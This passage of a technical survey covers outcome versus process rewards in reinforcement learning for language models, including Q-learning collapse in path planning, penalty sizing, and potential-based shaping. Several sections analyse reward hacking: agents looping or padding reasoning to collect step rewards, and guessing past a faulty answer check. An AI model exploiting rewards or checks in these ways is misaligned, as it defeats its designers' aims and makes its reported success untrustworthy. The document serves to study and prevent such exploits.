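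In TBRM, no step copies its value from the next one, so the value of B can't propagate back to an illegal jump. In the four-node graph, a failed attempt A, D, B, T would lower the combined probability of all its moves, including D→B. A successful attempt A, B, T would raise the probability of B→T again. In this respect, TBRM behaves more like a policy gradient than Q-learning.

A learner can also be at fault when the reward is right and no history is missing. Yuan and colleagues constructed a case with two actions, worth 1 and 0, where the usual step-by-step approach fails. A version of their method, TBRM, that keeps the previous round's value estimate fixed gets stuck on a poor solution, whereas TBRM itself finds the best one.

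Random Policy Valuation for Diverse Reasoning (ROVER), from He et al., replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with an average over all possible next tokens. Each token's value is then the expected reward from continuing at random, which is normally a poor guide to action. It is enough in a tree with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, because a token there has a value above zero exactly when some continuation succeeds. An agent that always takes the highest-valued token therefore never enters a branch where every continuation fails (Theorem 3.1).

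In the four-node graph with the full path as the state, moving from A to B would be worth 1/4, because a random next node is T one time in four and any other node breaks the path. Moving from A to D would be worth 0. Averaging would not be enough without the full path in the state. If the state were only the target and current node, D→B would have the same value as A→B, since both would take the value of B.

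The version for large models departs from the theorem. It adds each attempt's outcome, minus the average outcome for the same question, to every token's target, so the reward doesn't have to pass back through a chain of estimates. It also defines a token's Q-value as the change in its log probability since the last round of sampling. The average of these changes over the vocabulary rises when the model spreads its probability more evenly, so the next-state term seems to measure this evenness more than the chance of success. Consistent with this, the variety of the model's answers collapsed when He and colleagues removed the term.

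**Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO).** Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, train a second network to estimate V, the value of the text so far. The Q-value of a token is V plus β times the logarithm of the token's probability. The loss for each token is

[V(now) + β log(π(token)/π_ref(token)) − r − G(next)]²

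where r is zero until the last token and G(next) is an estimate for the text that follows. A setting λ, from 0 to 1, controls where G comes from. At 0 it comes from the value network's estimate one token later, which is bootstrapping. At 1 it comes from what actually happened in the rest of the attempt. Training uses a fixed collection of 20 attempts per problem by the original model, with more weight on attempts that the current model would be likely to make.

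The table compares each method's result with the best competing method's result in the same paper. AIME 2024 is a competition for strong high-school students, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| | TBRM | ROVER | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the next state | none | average over all tokens | none in the best runs (λ = 1) |
| Point where the outcome enters | once per attempt | every token | last token |
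| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Gemma 1.1 7B |
| Benchmark | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
| Accuracy before training | 10.6% | 11.5% | 39.7% |
| Accuracy after training | 30.5% | 30.6% | 64.5% |
| Strongest rival | GRPO, 28.9% | DAPO, a variant of GRPO, 20.8% | DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, 63.5% |

The gains over other methods vary widely. TBRM beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 points across six benchmarks. ROVER beat the best competing method by 7.3 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. Still, none of the three methods collapsed or needed a process reward. When Ji and colleagues added step scores to DQO, accuracy on GSM8K rose by only about half a point.

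They also published an example in which the model wrote a false equation while solving a problem about baseball cards, and the estimate of V fell from 0.67 to 0.10 at that point. The estimate later rose to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong. This is one selected example from the training data, but it shows that a value network trained only on outcomes can learn to lower its estimate after a bad step.

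An outcome reward can be enough because the state contains the full text, but that is probably not the only reason TBRM, DQO and ROVER work. Wang and colleagues' model collapsed because Q-learning took the maximum over every possible next node, including nodes that no edge leads to. TBRM and the best version of DQO don't bootstrap between steps, and ROVER takes an average instead of the maximum.

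Ji and colleagues came closest to testing bootstrapping when they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95. At 0.95, the weight of later evidence shrinks by 5% with every token, so an outcome 100 tokens away has a weight below 1%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 60.2%, and they report that it dropped quickly as λ decreased further. Bootstrapping did harm, but at 0.95 the model was still far better than before training. This is some evidence that large models with the full text as their state do not collapse as easily. It isn't conclusive, because the value network learned from the tokens in a fixed set of attempts and never took a maximum over untried tokens.

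A direct test would be to train the same large model by plain Q-learning on outcomes alone, once with the full text and once with most of the history hidden. None of the three papers includes this test.

These results also don't show that the models reason well, since the reward depended only on the final answer. In the egg problem, the false step 48 − 5 = 44 still leads to the right number of boxes, so under an answer check its correct Q-value is as high as that of the true step. The fault lies with the check, because even a perfect learner would give both steps the same value.

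### What outcomes can teach in principle

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome rewards requires only moderately more data than learning from a reward for every step, even though one reward for a whole attempt gives the agent less information.

They start from a fixed collection of attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. From a set of candidate step-reward functions, they choose the one whose sums best match the totals, by least squares. They then fill in the missing step rewards and pass the data to any algorithm that needs them. Theorem 1 limits how wrong the filled-in rewards can be about a policy's total reward. Up to a constant, the error is at most

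H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate functions and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a given error, n has to grow with H³, so doubling the length of each attempt requires about eight times as many attempts, other things being equal. This growth is substantial, but it is polynomial rather than exponential in H.

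The factor C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state. Suppose a task consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, the state is the number of the current choice, and the data come from random guessing. A policy that always makes the same 20 choices takes each of them twice as often as the data do, so C is 2. If the data had to cover whole attempts instead, the ratio would be 2²⁰, about a million. Researchers had widely assumed that learning from outcomes required coverage of whole attempts, but the theorem shows that coverage of individual actions in each state is enough.

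Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards work better in practice, the likely reason is the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This fits the idea that the learner is at fault. But their theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fails in the path-planning task when the state consists of the target and current node.

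Suppose a path has two halves that meet at a node, and each half has a legal and an illegal version of the same length. If the outcome were a sum of step rewards, the outcomes of the fully legal and fully illegal paths would add up to the same total as those of the two mixed paths, because both pairs contain the same four halves. But the fully legal path has an outcome of 1 and the other three have outcomes of 0, so the totals are 1 and 0, and no set of step rewards can reproduce them.

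With the flag in the state, the outcome is again a sum of step rewards, with 1 for a legal final move on a valid path and 0 for everything else. Using the full text as the state has the same effect but makes coverage much harder. The states then form a tree, so the data cover a step only if they contain exactly the same text up to that point. Covering steps becomes as hard as covering whole attempts, and in the example with 20 choices, C rises from 2 to about a million. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little unless the policy stays close to the one that produced the data. A short summary of the history, such as the flag, avoids this problem if someone knows what to put in it.

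The theorem also takes the data as given, and an agent that has to explore to collect its own data faces a harder task. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that can handle this task with outcome feedback alone, but identifies a fundamental gap between outcome feedback and step feedback in that setting.

### A diagnostic procedure

The easiest first step is to take a random sample of attempts that earned the full reward and ask people who know the task whether they would accept each one, without telling them which model or training run it came from. If they reject many of them, the check is faulty. The sample should be random because one chosen for looking suspicious will exaggerate the problem. If hardly any attempts earn the full reward, this audit reveals little, and the learner is more likely to be at fault.

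The next step is to compare the Q-values of valid and invalid steps in states where the agent could take either. An invalid step may have a high value because the check is faulty and the step is worth that much under it, or because the agent has learned the wrong value. To find out which, the tester can continue from the invalid step many times with the best policy available and record how often the whole attempt passes the check. If the step has a value of 0.6 and about 60% of the continuations pass, the agent has learned the reward correctly and the check is at fault. If none pass, the value is wrong. In the four-node graph, the collapsed agent gives the jump D→B a value of 0.6, although no path that contains it passes.

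Models trained with plain policy gradients have no Q-values to compare, but the same continuations show whether the check rewards invalid steps.

If the values are wrong, the learner can be tested by adding a summary of the history to the state and retraining with the same reward, amount of data and starting model. For path planning, the summary is the flag. For a language model, it could be a short marker in the text that records whether every step so far has passed a rule. If valid and invalid steps now receive different values, the learner was missing the history. If they don't, the next thing to try is discounting, which stops inflated values from sustaining each other, and then a method that bootstraps less. The audit should come before any of these changes, because a better learner will find the exploit in a faulty check sooner.

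## Writing a rule that checks each step

In path planning, a program can check every step, because a move is valid exactly when an edge leads from the current node to the next one. Wang and colleagues turned this check into a process reward. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for any move that doesn't follow an edge. A valid move to any other node earns 0. An illegal jump straight to the target both earns 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0.

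The reward for each step depends only on that step. Reaching the target earns 1 even if the agent made illegal moves on the way, but each illegal move earns −1. A path that reaches the target with n illegal moves therefore earns 1 − n in total, so only a valid path can earn 1.

The best policies under this reward are therefore the ones the designer wants, but the reward doesn't rank the other policies correctly. Suppose one agent finds a valid path 60% of the time and otherwise arrives with four illegal moves. Its average total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. An agent that always makes one illegal move never succeeds, yet its total is higher, at 0. By the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, this reward is hackable. This is harmless if training reaches the best policy, but a rising process reward during training doesn't guarantee that more paths are valid.

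### What each move is worth

As before, fix a target T and write V(k) for the highest Q-value among the moves available at node k. There is no discounting, so the values are stable when

Q(j→k) = reward for the move + V(k)

No path can collect more than 1, because the agent earns the 1 only on arrival and every other reward is zero or negative. If a legal route leads from k to T, V(k) is therefore 1. If there is no legal route, the agent has to break a rule at least once to arrive, so it can't collect more than 0. It can always get 0 by jumping straight to T, so V(k) is 0.

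Putting these two values into the equation gives

Q(j→k) = edge(j,k) + reach(k) − 1

where edge(j,k) is 1 if there is an edge from j to k and 0 otherwise, and reach(k) is 1 if a legal route leads from k to the target and 0 otherwise. The target counts as reaching itself, so the formula also covers the final move. In words, a move's value is adjacency plus reachability minus 1. It is 1 for a legal move to a useful node, 0 if the move is legal or the node useful but not both, and −1 if neither holds. These are the limits in Theorem 5.2.

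Here are the values for the four-node graph with edges A→B, B→T and A→D, next to the earlier ones.

| Move | Is there an edge? | Can the next node reach T? | Value with outcome reward only | Value with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | yes | yes | 0.6 | 1 |
| B→T | yes | yes | 0.6 | 1 |
| A→D | yes | no | 0.6 | 0 |
| A→T | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| D→B | no | yes | 0.6 | 0 |
| B→D | no | no | 0.6 | −1 |

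The value of the jump from D to B still includes the full value of the best move at B, as it did under the outcome reward. But the jump now has a penalty of 1, which cancels that value, so D is worth 0, and so is the move from A to D.

The penalty also falls on the illegal jump itself, and no longer on the legal move from B to T that follows it. B→T is now worth 1 however the agent got to B, so a run of penalized episodes can't lower its value.

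The process reward does this without the "valid" or "broken" flag, because each move's reward depends only on the target, the current node and the next node. The model's scores can depend on all three.

A value of 0 doesn't show whether a move is legal. The legal move A→D and the illegal jump D→B are both worth 0. This only matters if the agent ends up in a dead end like D, where all the best moves are illegal jumps worth 0. An agent that starts at D will break a rule, but an agent at A has no reason to go there.

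Theorem 5.2 also proves that training reaches these values if the agent keeps trying every move. Each update removes a fixed share of the remaining difference between a value and its new estimate. If that share is 10%, about 12% of the difference is left after 20 updates. However, the value of a move can settle only after the values at the next node do, so long routes take longer to learn.

### Storing edges and routes separately

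Theorem 5.2 treats every combination of target, current node and next node as a separate value. With 100 nodes, that makes a million values. Theorem 5.3 covers a simplified one-layer transformer, with its attention fixed on the target, that has far fewer numbers to work with. Its score for a move is the sum of two entries:

score = M[current node, next node] + W[target, next node]

Each table has 10,000 entries for 100 nodes. Two such tables can represent the values above because adjacency depends only on the current and next nodes, and reachability depends only on the target and next nodes, though they can't represent every possible set of a million values. The theorem shows that at any stable point, M holds adjacency minus 1 and W holds reachability.

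The scores determine the split between the tables only up to a constant for each next node. For moves to B in the four-node graph, M contains 0 for A→B and −1 for D→B, and W contains 1. Adding 3 to both entries in M and subtracting 3 from the one in W changes none of the scores. Wang and colleagues allow for these constants, which don't affect which path the model chooses.

In this model, an edge learned on the way to one target also counts for every other target. This may partly explain why the trained models did well on pairs they had not seen, although the theorem describes only the stable points and doesn't prove that training reaches them.

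### Starting values and cycles

Theorem 5.2 assumes that all values start at zero, and the proof of Theorem 5.3 assumes that the graph has no cycles. Both assumptions rule out inflated values.

For example, if the four-node graph also had an edge B→A, the values of A→B and B→A could both start at 5. Moving back and forth is legal and carries no penalty, so each value would be updated from the other and both would stay at 5, as inflated values did under the outcome reward. This can't happen if all values start at zero, because no estimate then rises above the true best value at its node.

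If the graph has no edge B→A, moving back from B to A incurs a penalty of 1. An inflated value then loses 1 each time it passes round the loop, until it reaches the correct level. In a graph without cycles, every loop contains at least one illegal move, so the inflation always disappears. Either condition is therefore enough for a model that keeps a separate value for each combination.

A language model's scores don't start at zero after imitation training, and many real tasks allow an agent to undo a step. In those cases, the theorems don't guarantee that process rewards produce the right values. Discounting would again rule out the circularity, but it would also make long routes worth less.

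### What happened in training

Wang and colleagues trained with the process reward on the same 100-node graph where the outcome-only version had fallen to near-zero accuracy. Q-learning was about as accurate as the policy gradient on the training pairs and clearly more accurate on the test pairs.

This doesn't show that Q-learning is the better algorithm, because the two algorithms received different rewards. Q-learning received a penalty for each illegal move, while the policy gradient received a reward based only on whether the whole path was valid. The paper includes no run in which the policy gradient received the process reward. The comparison between the two versions of Q-learning is cleaner because they used the same base model and differed only in their reward.

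Q-learning also worked off-policy. Accuracy was about as high as before when the base model, rather than the model in training, generated all the paths. Theorem 5.2 predicts this because its limits don't depend on which model chose the moves, as long as every move keeps occurring. The plain policy gradient has no such guarantee because it assumes that the attempts come from the current model.

The process reward also kept the model's paths diverse, whereas the model trained with the policy gradient had drifted towards a single path per pair. In Q-learning, the value of every legal move to a useful node tends towards 1, so several good moves end up tied and random sampling can produce any of them. These ties include only good moves, unlike those in the collapsed model, which were harmful because they included the bad moves as well.

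Sampling needs care, however, because the scores of good and bad moves differ by only 1. To turn scores into probabilities, a model divides them by a setting called the *temperature* and applies the exponential function. At a temperature of 1, a move with a score of 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely as a move with a score of 0. If 5 of 100 possible moves are good and the other 95 have a score of 0, the model would choose a good move only about 13% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it would do so about 99.9% of the time and still spread its choices evenly over the five. These percentages are calculated from the theorem's limits, not measured. Wang and colleagues compared diversity and accuracy over a range of temperatures and found that Q-learning stayed diverse at high accuracy.

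They also looked at the scores themselves in a model with its attention fixed on the target. For paths starting at one node, the scores of the valid next moves gradually became the highest and moved closer together. This supports the theory's main prediction, but they rescaled the scores for each target to run from 0 to 1, so the plot confirms how the moves rank and not the exact values of 1, 0 and −1.

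Reinforcement learning was slower when it included start-target pairs that the base model had never practised. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model fails more often on such pairs at first, which disrupts what it had already learned. Q-learning, unlike the plain policy gradient, also updates the model after failed attempts.

A further experiment used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the agent rearranges stacked blocks one move at a time. Four blocks can form 73 arrangements. Each arrangement is a node, and an edge joins two arrangements if a single move turns one into the other. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 50,000 paths. The paths included every edge at least once, but the model's weights represented the rare edges poorly. Both the policy gradient and Q-learning improved this representation, and Q-learning recovered almost all the edges.

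The Blocksworld result concerns learned adjacency, not accuracy, because the imitation data covered all pairs of arrangements and left no unseen pairs to test. If Q-learning also received the process reward here, the result would be expected, since that reward directly penalises each missing edge. However, every move in Blocksworld can be undone, so the graph has many cycles, and learning succeeded outside the conditions of Theorem 5.3.

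All of these models were tiny, and the main one had a vocabulary of little more than 100 tokens. A full language model has to recognise the same step in many wordings, and these experiments don't test that.

### How large the penalty must be

Without discounting, any penalty above zero makes an illegal jump worth less than a valid route, although errors in the value estimates can hide the difference if the penalty is small. With discounting, a small penalty may not be enough, because a jump gets the reward sooner.

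Take γ = 0.9 and a valid route of ten steps. The reward arrives nine steps after the first move, so the route is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.387. An immediate jump to the target is worth 1 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, the jump is worth 0.5, and an agent with perfectly correct Q-values will take it. The penalty must exceed 1 − 0.387 = 0.613. For a valid route of n steps, the condition is

penalty > 1 − γⁿ⁻¹

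A three-step route requires a penalty of more than 0.19, and a fifty-step route requires more than 0.994. A designer who tests only short problems could therefore choose a penalty that fails on long ones. A penalty of 1 is enough for any length, because it makes an immediate jump worth 0, while a valid route is always worth more than 0.

A penalty must be larger if it arrives late. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how much larger for robots that must avoid accidents. In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian, so no action can prevent the collision. Let H be the largest possible number of steps between the point where an accident becomes unavoidable and the accident. After the accident, the agent receives a penalty C on every step forever.

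In the worst case, the unsafe action earns the highest possible reward for H steps before the penalties begin, while the safe action earns only the lowest possible reward forever. Comparing the two discounted totals gives Lemma 3.1, which guarantees that every unsafe action has a lower Q-value than every safe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 0.11 if the accident comes one step later and 1.87 if it comes ten steps later. As one-time penalties, these would be about 1.1 and 18.7. The bound is cautious, since few unsafe actions earn the maximum reward and few safe ones earn the minimum. But the same reasoning applies to a rule that detects an invalid step only several steps later, when discounting has shrunk the penalty.

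Making the penalty huge can slow training. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tested penalties between 0 and 5 with Q-learning on a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A quarter of the time, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. Agents trained with small penalties still entered the lava, while large penalties made training take longer.

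They also describe a case in which the agent breaks the rule to finish sooner. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and an unsafe state that ends the attempt is closer than the goal. If the penalty for entering that state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the best policy is to enter it. The safe route is best only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2. A designer who adds a small penalty per step to encourage short solutions may therefore have to raise the penalty for invalid steps.

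Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent calculate the penalty, so they don't have to choose it by hand. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty. In the path-planning task, correct values range from 0 to 1, so this method would give a penalty of 1, the same as Wang and colleagues use. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theory covers violations that end the attempt, and an agent in the path-planning task can continue after an illegal jump.

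### Paying for valid steps

Rewarding valid steps as well as penalising invalid ones would give the agent positive feedback long before it first reaches the target, but any reward it can collect repeatedly also gives it an incentive not to finish.

Add the edge B→A to the four-node graph again, so that the agent can legally go back and forth between A and B. Suppose each valid step pays 0.2, reaching T still pays 1, and γ is 0.9. Going from A to T by way of B is worth

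0.2 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 1) = 1.28

Circling between A and B forever is worth

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9² × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0

The policy that earns the most reward never reaches the target. Every step it takes is valid, so the penalty for illegal moves doesn't prevent this. This is reward hacking, since the measured reward rises while the success rate falls to zero.

A smaller reward per step can avoid the problem. In this graph, circling is the best policy only if the reward per step is above about 0.11. But this threshold depends on the discount factor, and with γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.01. Without discounting or a length limit, any positive reward per step makes endless circling the best policy.

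Removing the cycles doesn't fully solve the problem either. With a reward of 0.2 per step and γ = 0.9, a ten-step route to the target is worth 1.69 and a two-step route is worth 1.28, so the agent chooses the longer one. The equivalent in written reasoning is padding. A rule that rewarded each true calculation in the egg problem would give another reward every time the model repeated 4 × 12 = 48.

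In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they added a reward for progress towards the goal, the agent rode in a loop and kept collecting it. Part of every lap brings the bicycle closer to the goal, so if moving away isn't penalized, every lap earns a net reward. The agent used a version of Sarsa, not Q-learning, but the loop doesn't depend on that difference, because circling does earn more reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*) traced such failures to step rewards that aren't potential-based, meaning they don't equal the discounted change in a score assigned to each state.

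Language models make the same mistake when they write reward rules. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write step rewards as short programs for agents in small grid worlds. The agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

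With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, a reward of 0.02 on every step forever would be worth 2.0, as much as the 0.2 in the example above, even though 0.02 is tiny compared with the reward for finishing. The agent collects less than 2.0 because real episodes have a time limit and turning earns nothing, but it evidently still collects enough to make the behavior worthwhile.

The usual fix is to reward each milestone only once. In one run of the key-and-door task, the first program rewarded picking up the key and opening the door once each, but it also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. After a short trial with this program, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The language model then removed the per-step reward and added a bonus for reaching new parts of the grid, and the success rate in the next trial was 67%. After two more revisions and full training,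 it was 99%. Each revision changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to removing the per-step reward.

The table shows average success rates over ten runs on four of the tasks.

| Task | No step rewards | Language model's first program | After up to three revisions | Program written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
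| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Finding a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Step rewards helped most in tasks with clear milestones, where an agent without these rewards rarely reached the goal. In the last two tasks, they lowered the success rate, even when people wrote them.

The revisions worked largely because of a standing list of mistakes to avoid, which included a warning against rewarding every step. With only the success rate and average reward as feedback, the revised programs reached 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. Adding the list raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, though only the corridor gain was statistically clear. When Wang, Tang and colleagues put the warnings and full documentation into the first request, revising the program no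 longer made a reliable difference with any of the three language models they tested. The designer's knowing about repeated rewards from the start seems to matter more than revision.

They also used a simple alarm to catch such loops, which went off when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. The alarm needs a meaningful success rate to work. Two running tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded rate was always zero. The alarm went off every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

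A one-time bonus can still change the best policy. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.2 the first time it visits a node one step off the route, and then has to come back. With γ = 0.9, the direct two-step route is worth 0.9. The detour delays the final reward by two steps but is worth 0.2 + 0.9³ = 0.929, so the agent takes it. The loss is limited because the agent can collect the bonus only once.

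One-time rewards also cause a problem for Q-learning, because whether a visit earns a reward depends on whether the agent has been there before. A model whose scores depend only on the target and the current node can't represent that. Its estimate would average first and later visits, just as the outcome-only model averaged valid and invalid arrivals. A penalty for each illegal move avoids this because it is the same on every visit.

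### What the rule has to know

The program that gives the process reward must have access to the true edges, but it doesn't need information about which legal moves lead to the target. The rule gives A→B and A→D the same reward of 0, and Q-learning learns from the later values that D is a dead end. So the designer only has to define which steps are valid, which is often much easier than defining which are useful. For example, a rule for arithmetic can check that 48 − 5 = 43 without checking whether the problem calls for subtraction.

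A single wrong entry in the list of edges can bring the exploit back. If the rule treats A→T as an edge, the jump carries no penalty, so it is worth as much as the correct move to B, or more if there is discounting. This reward includes no final check of the whole path to catch the jump. If the rule leaves out the real edge A→B, the correct move is worth 0, the same as the illegal jump to T and the move to the dead end, so the agent can't tell the three apart.

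Steps that the rule doesn't check cause a similar problem. If the rule for the egg problem checks only written equations, a model could avoid the penalty by stating in words that 44 eggs are left, or by leaving out the step. A rule that checks every move on a graph has no such gap, which is one reason path planning is an unusually favourable case.

If the rule misses some illegal jumps at random, rather than consistently missing the same ones, the agent can't predict which jumps will go unpunished, so the misses only lower the average penalty. In the ten-step example with γ = 0.9, the average penalty has to exceed 0.613, so a penalty of 1 still works if the rule catches about 62% of the jumps.

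False alarms do much more damage, because a long valid route gives the rule many chances to make one. If each valid step has a 6% chance of drawing a penalty of 1, the expected penalties over ten steps add up to about 0.39 after discounting. This is slightly more than the route's value of 0.387 before penalties, so the route ends up worth less than the illegal jump, which is worth 0 if the rule always catches it. A rule that judges 94% of valid steps correctly can therefore still teach the agent to cheat on a ten-step problem.

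## Choosing step rewards that keep or change the best policy

Rewards for valid steps can teach an agent to circle or to pad its work, because it can collect them again and again. Ng and colleagues found a form of step reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the state's *potential*, which might be a rough guess at how close the agent is to finishing. On top of the ordinary reward, each step from s to s′ then earns

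F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *potential-based shaping*, a step to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a step back down takes the bonus away.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Correct Q-values satisfy

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

If chance affects the result of a step, they satisfy it on average. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right. Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move inside the maximum:

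Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)]

The first bracket is the shaped reward, so this is the same equation as before with Q − Φ in place of Q. With γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, and the Q-values under the shaped reward must be

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action stays the best, however badly the designer chose Φ.

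In the four-node graph with the extra edge B→A, a reward of 0.2 for every valid step made circling between A and B worth 2.0, more than going to T. Now let the step rewards come from potentials of 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for T, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34, and moving back earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.42. Circling forever is then worth −0.2, and the route to T is worth 0.7. Without step rewards, circling would be worth 0 and the route to T 0.9. The potentials lower both values by 0.2, the potential of A, so going to T remains better.

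Ng and colleagues also proved that for any step reward without this form, there is some task in which adding it changes the best policy. Such a reward may still do no harm in a particular task, but the designer has to check.

### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

The last step of an attempt has no next action, so its Q-value is r. With shaping, the Q-value becomes r + γΦ(end) − Φ(s), which fits the formula only if Φ(end) is zero. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that depends on where and when it stopped. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, credit the requirement that Φ(end) be zero to Grześ (2017).

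Their own method, for simulated robots, meets the condition. A small vision-language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a network turns these choices into potentials between 0 and 0.9. The potential of every final state is set to 0. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the step that reaches it still earns at least 0.1 after shaping. The vision-language model sometimes picks the wrong image, but under the theorem such mistakes can slow learning without changing the best policy.

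*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimates of progress as the potential but leaves out this condition. Its proof assumes that episodes never end, so discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The paper checks the result on a three-state task. Moving forward twice ends the episode with a reward of 1, while staying gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 0.9.

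With a potential of 1 in every state except the last, the shaped value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the final state's discounted potential, so that state evidently had a potential of 1 too. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but a nonzero potential in the final state can change it. If the final state had a potential of −2 and the others had 0, finishing would be worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72. Going back and forth between the first two states would be worth about −0.47, so the best policy would never finish.

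Their method can also change the best policy when the agent moves on to its next subgoal. The language model scores progress towards the current subgoal, so the score might be 1 when the agent completes that subgoal and 0 at the start of the next step, which is scored against the new one. The two terms then no longer cancel, and each completed subgoal adds a one-time bonus. Scoring s′ against the new subgoal would fix this. There is no evidence yet on whether these potentials speed up learning, because the only training run had shaping switched off. Shaping would have needed about two calls to the language model for every step.

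### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with shaping behaves exactly like an agent without it whose Q-values started out higher by Φ(s). Suppose that Q = Q′ + Φ(s) holds before an update, where Q′ belongs to the shaped agent. The shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

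r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a)

Replacing Q′ + Φ with Q turns this into r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), which is the unshaped agent's correction. Both values move by the same amount, so they still differ by Φ(s) afterwards. The result applies to values in a table, and to agents that choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state.

Good starting values speed up learning. In the earlier three-step solution, the correct Q-values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Without shaping, the first step got no feedback until the third attempt. If the potentials of the three states equal those values, a first step into a hopeless state, with a potential of 0, immediately gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

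Shaping can therefore help a learner that is merely slow, but it doesn't fix the collapse in path planning if Φ depends only on the target and the current node. In that case, shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every move at a node, so tied moves stay tied.

A potential that supplies the missing history helps. Let Φ be 0 while the path is legal and −1 once it is broken, with no discounting. The first illegal move then gets a step reward of −1. A broken path earns no outcome reward at the target, but the potential rises from −1 to 0 there, which gives a step reward of +1 and cancels the earlier −1. The move from B to T is now worth 1 on both legal and broken paths, so a model whose scores don't depend on the history can represent its value.

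The result is almost the same as the edge penalty of Wang and colleagues, except that theirs applies to every illegal move, not just the first. The extra penalties apply only to paths that have already failed, so they don't change the best policies.

### Why shaping cannot repair a faulty check

The guarantee also applies when the best policy is an exploit. Suppose a final check accepts a guess with probability 1 and a real derivation with probability 0.8, because derivations sometimes contain a slip. In the state where the agent chooses between them, the Q-values are 1 for guessing and 0.8 for deriving. A potential of 0.3 in that state changes them to 0.7 and 0.5, and a potential of −5 changes them to 6 and 5.8. Guessing stays ahead by 0.2 whatever potential the designer chooses. Shaping didn't create this exploit and can't remove it, but it may help the agent find it sooner.

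Giving a low potential to the state after a guess doesn't help either. If that state has a potential of −5, the agent loses 5 reward when it writes the guess and gets the 5 back when it submits it. A half-trained agent may avoid guessing until its Q-values account for the later gain, so someone who tests it early in training could wrongly conclude that the exploit is gone.

An ordinary penalty can change the best policy because no later reward cancels it. A penalty of 0.5 for guessing lowers its value from 1 to 0.5, while deriving is still worth 0.8. Any penalty above 0.2 is enough to make deriving the better choice, if the designer can recognise every guess.

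With an imperfect detector, the penalty has to be larger. The panel of language models that Ren and colleagues used caught 61% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. At those rates, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the value of a guess by 0.305 on average, to 0.695, and the value of a derivation by 0.085, to 0.715. Deriving is then better by only 0.02, and guessing would be better if the penalty were below about 0.45.

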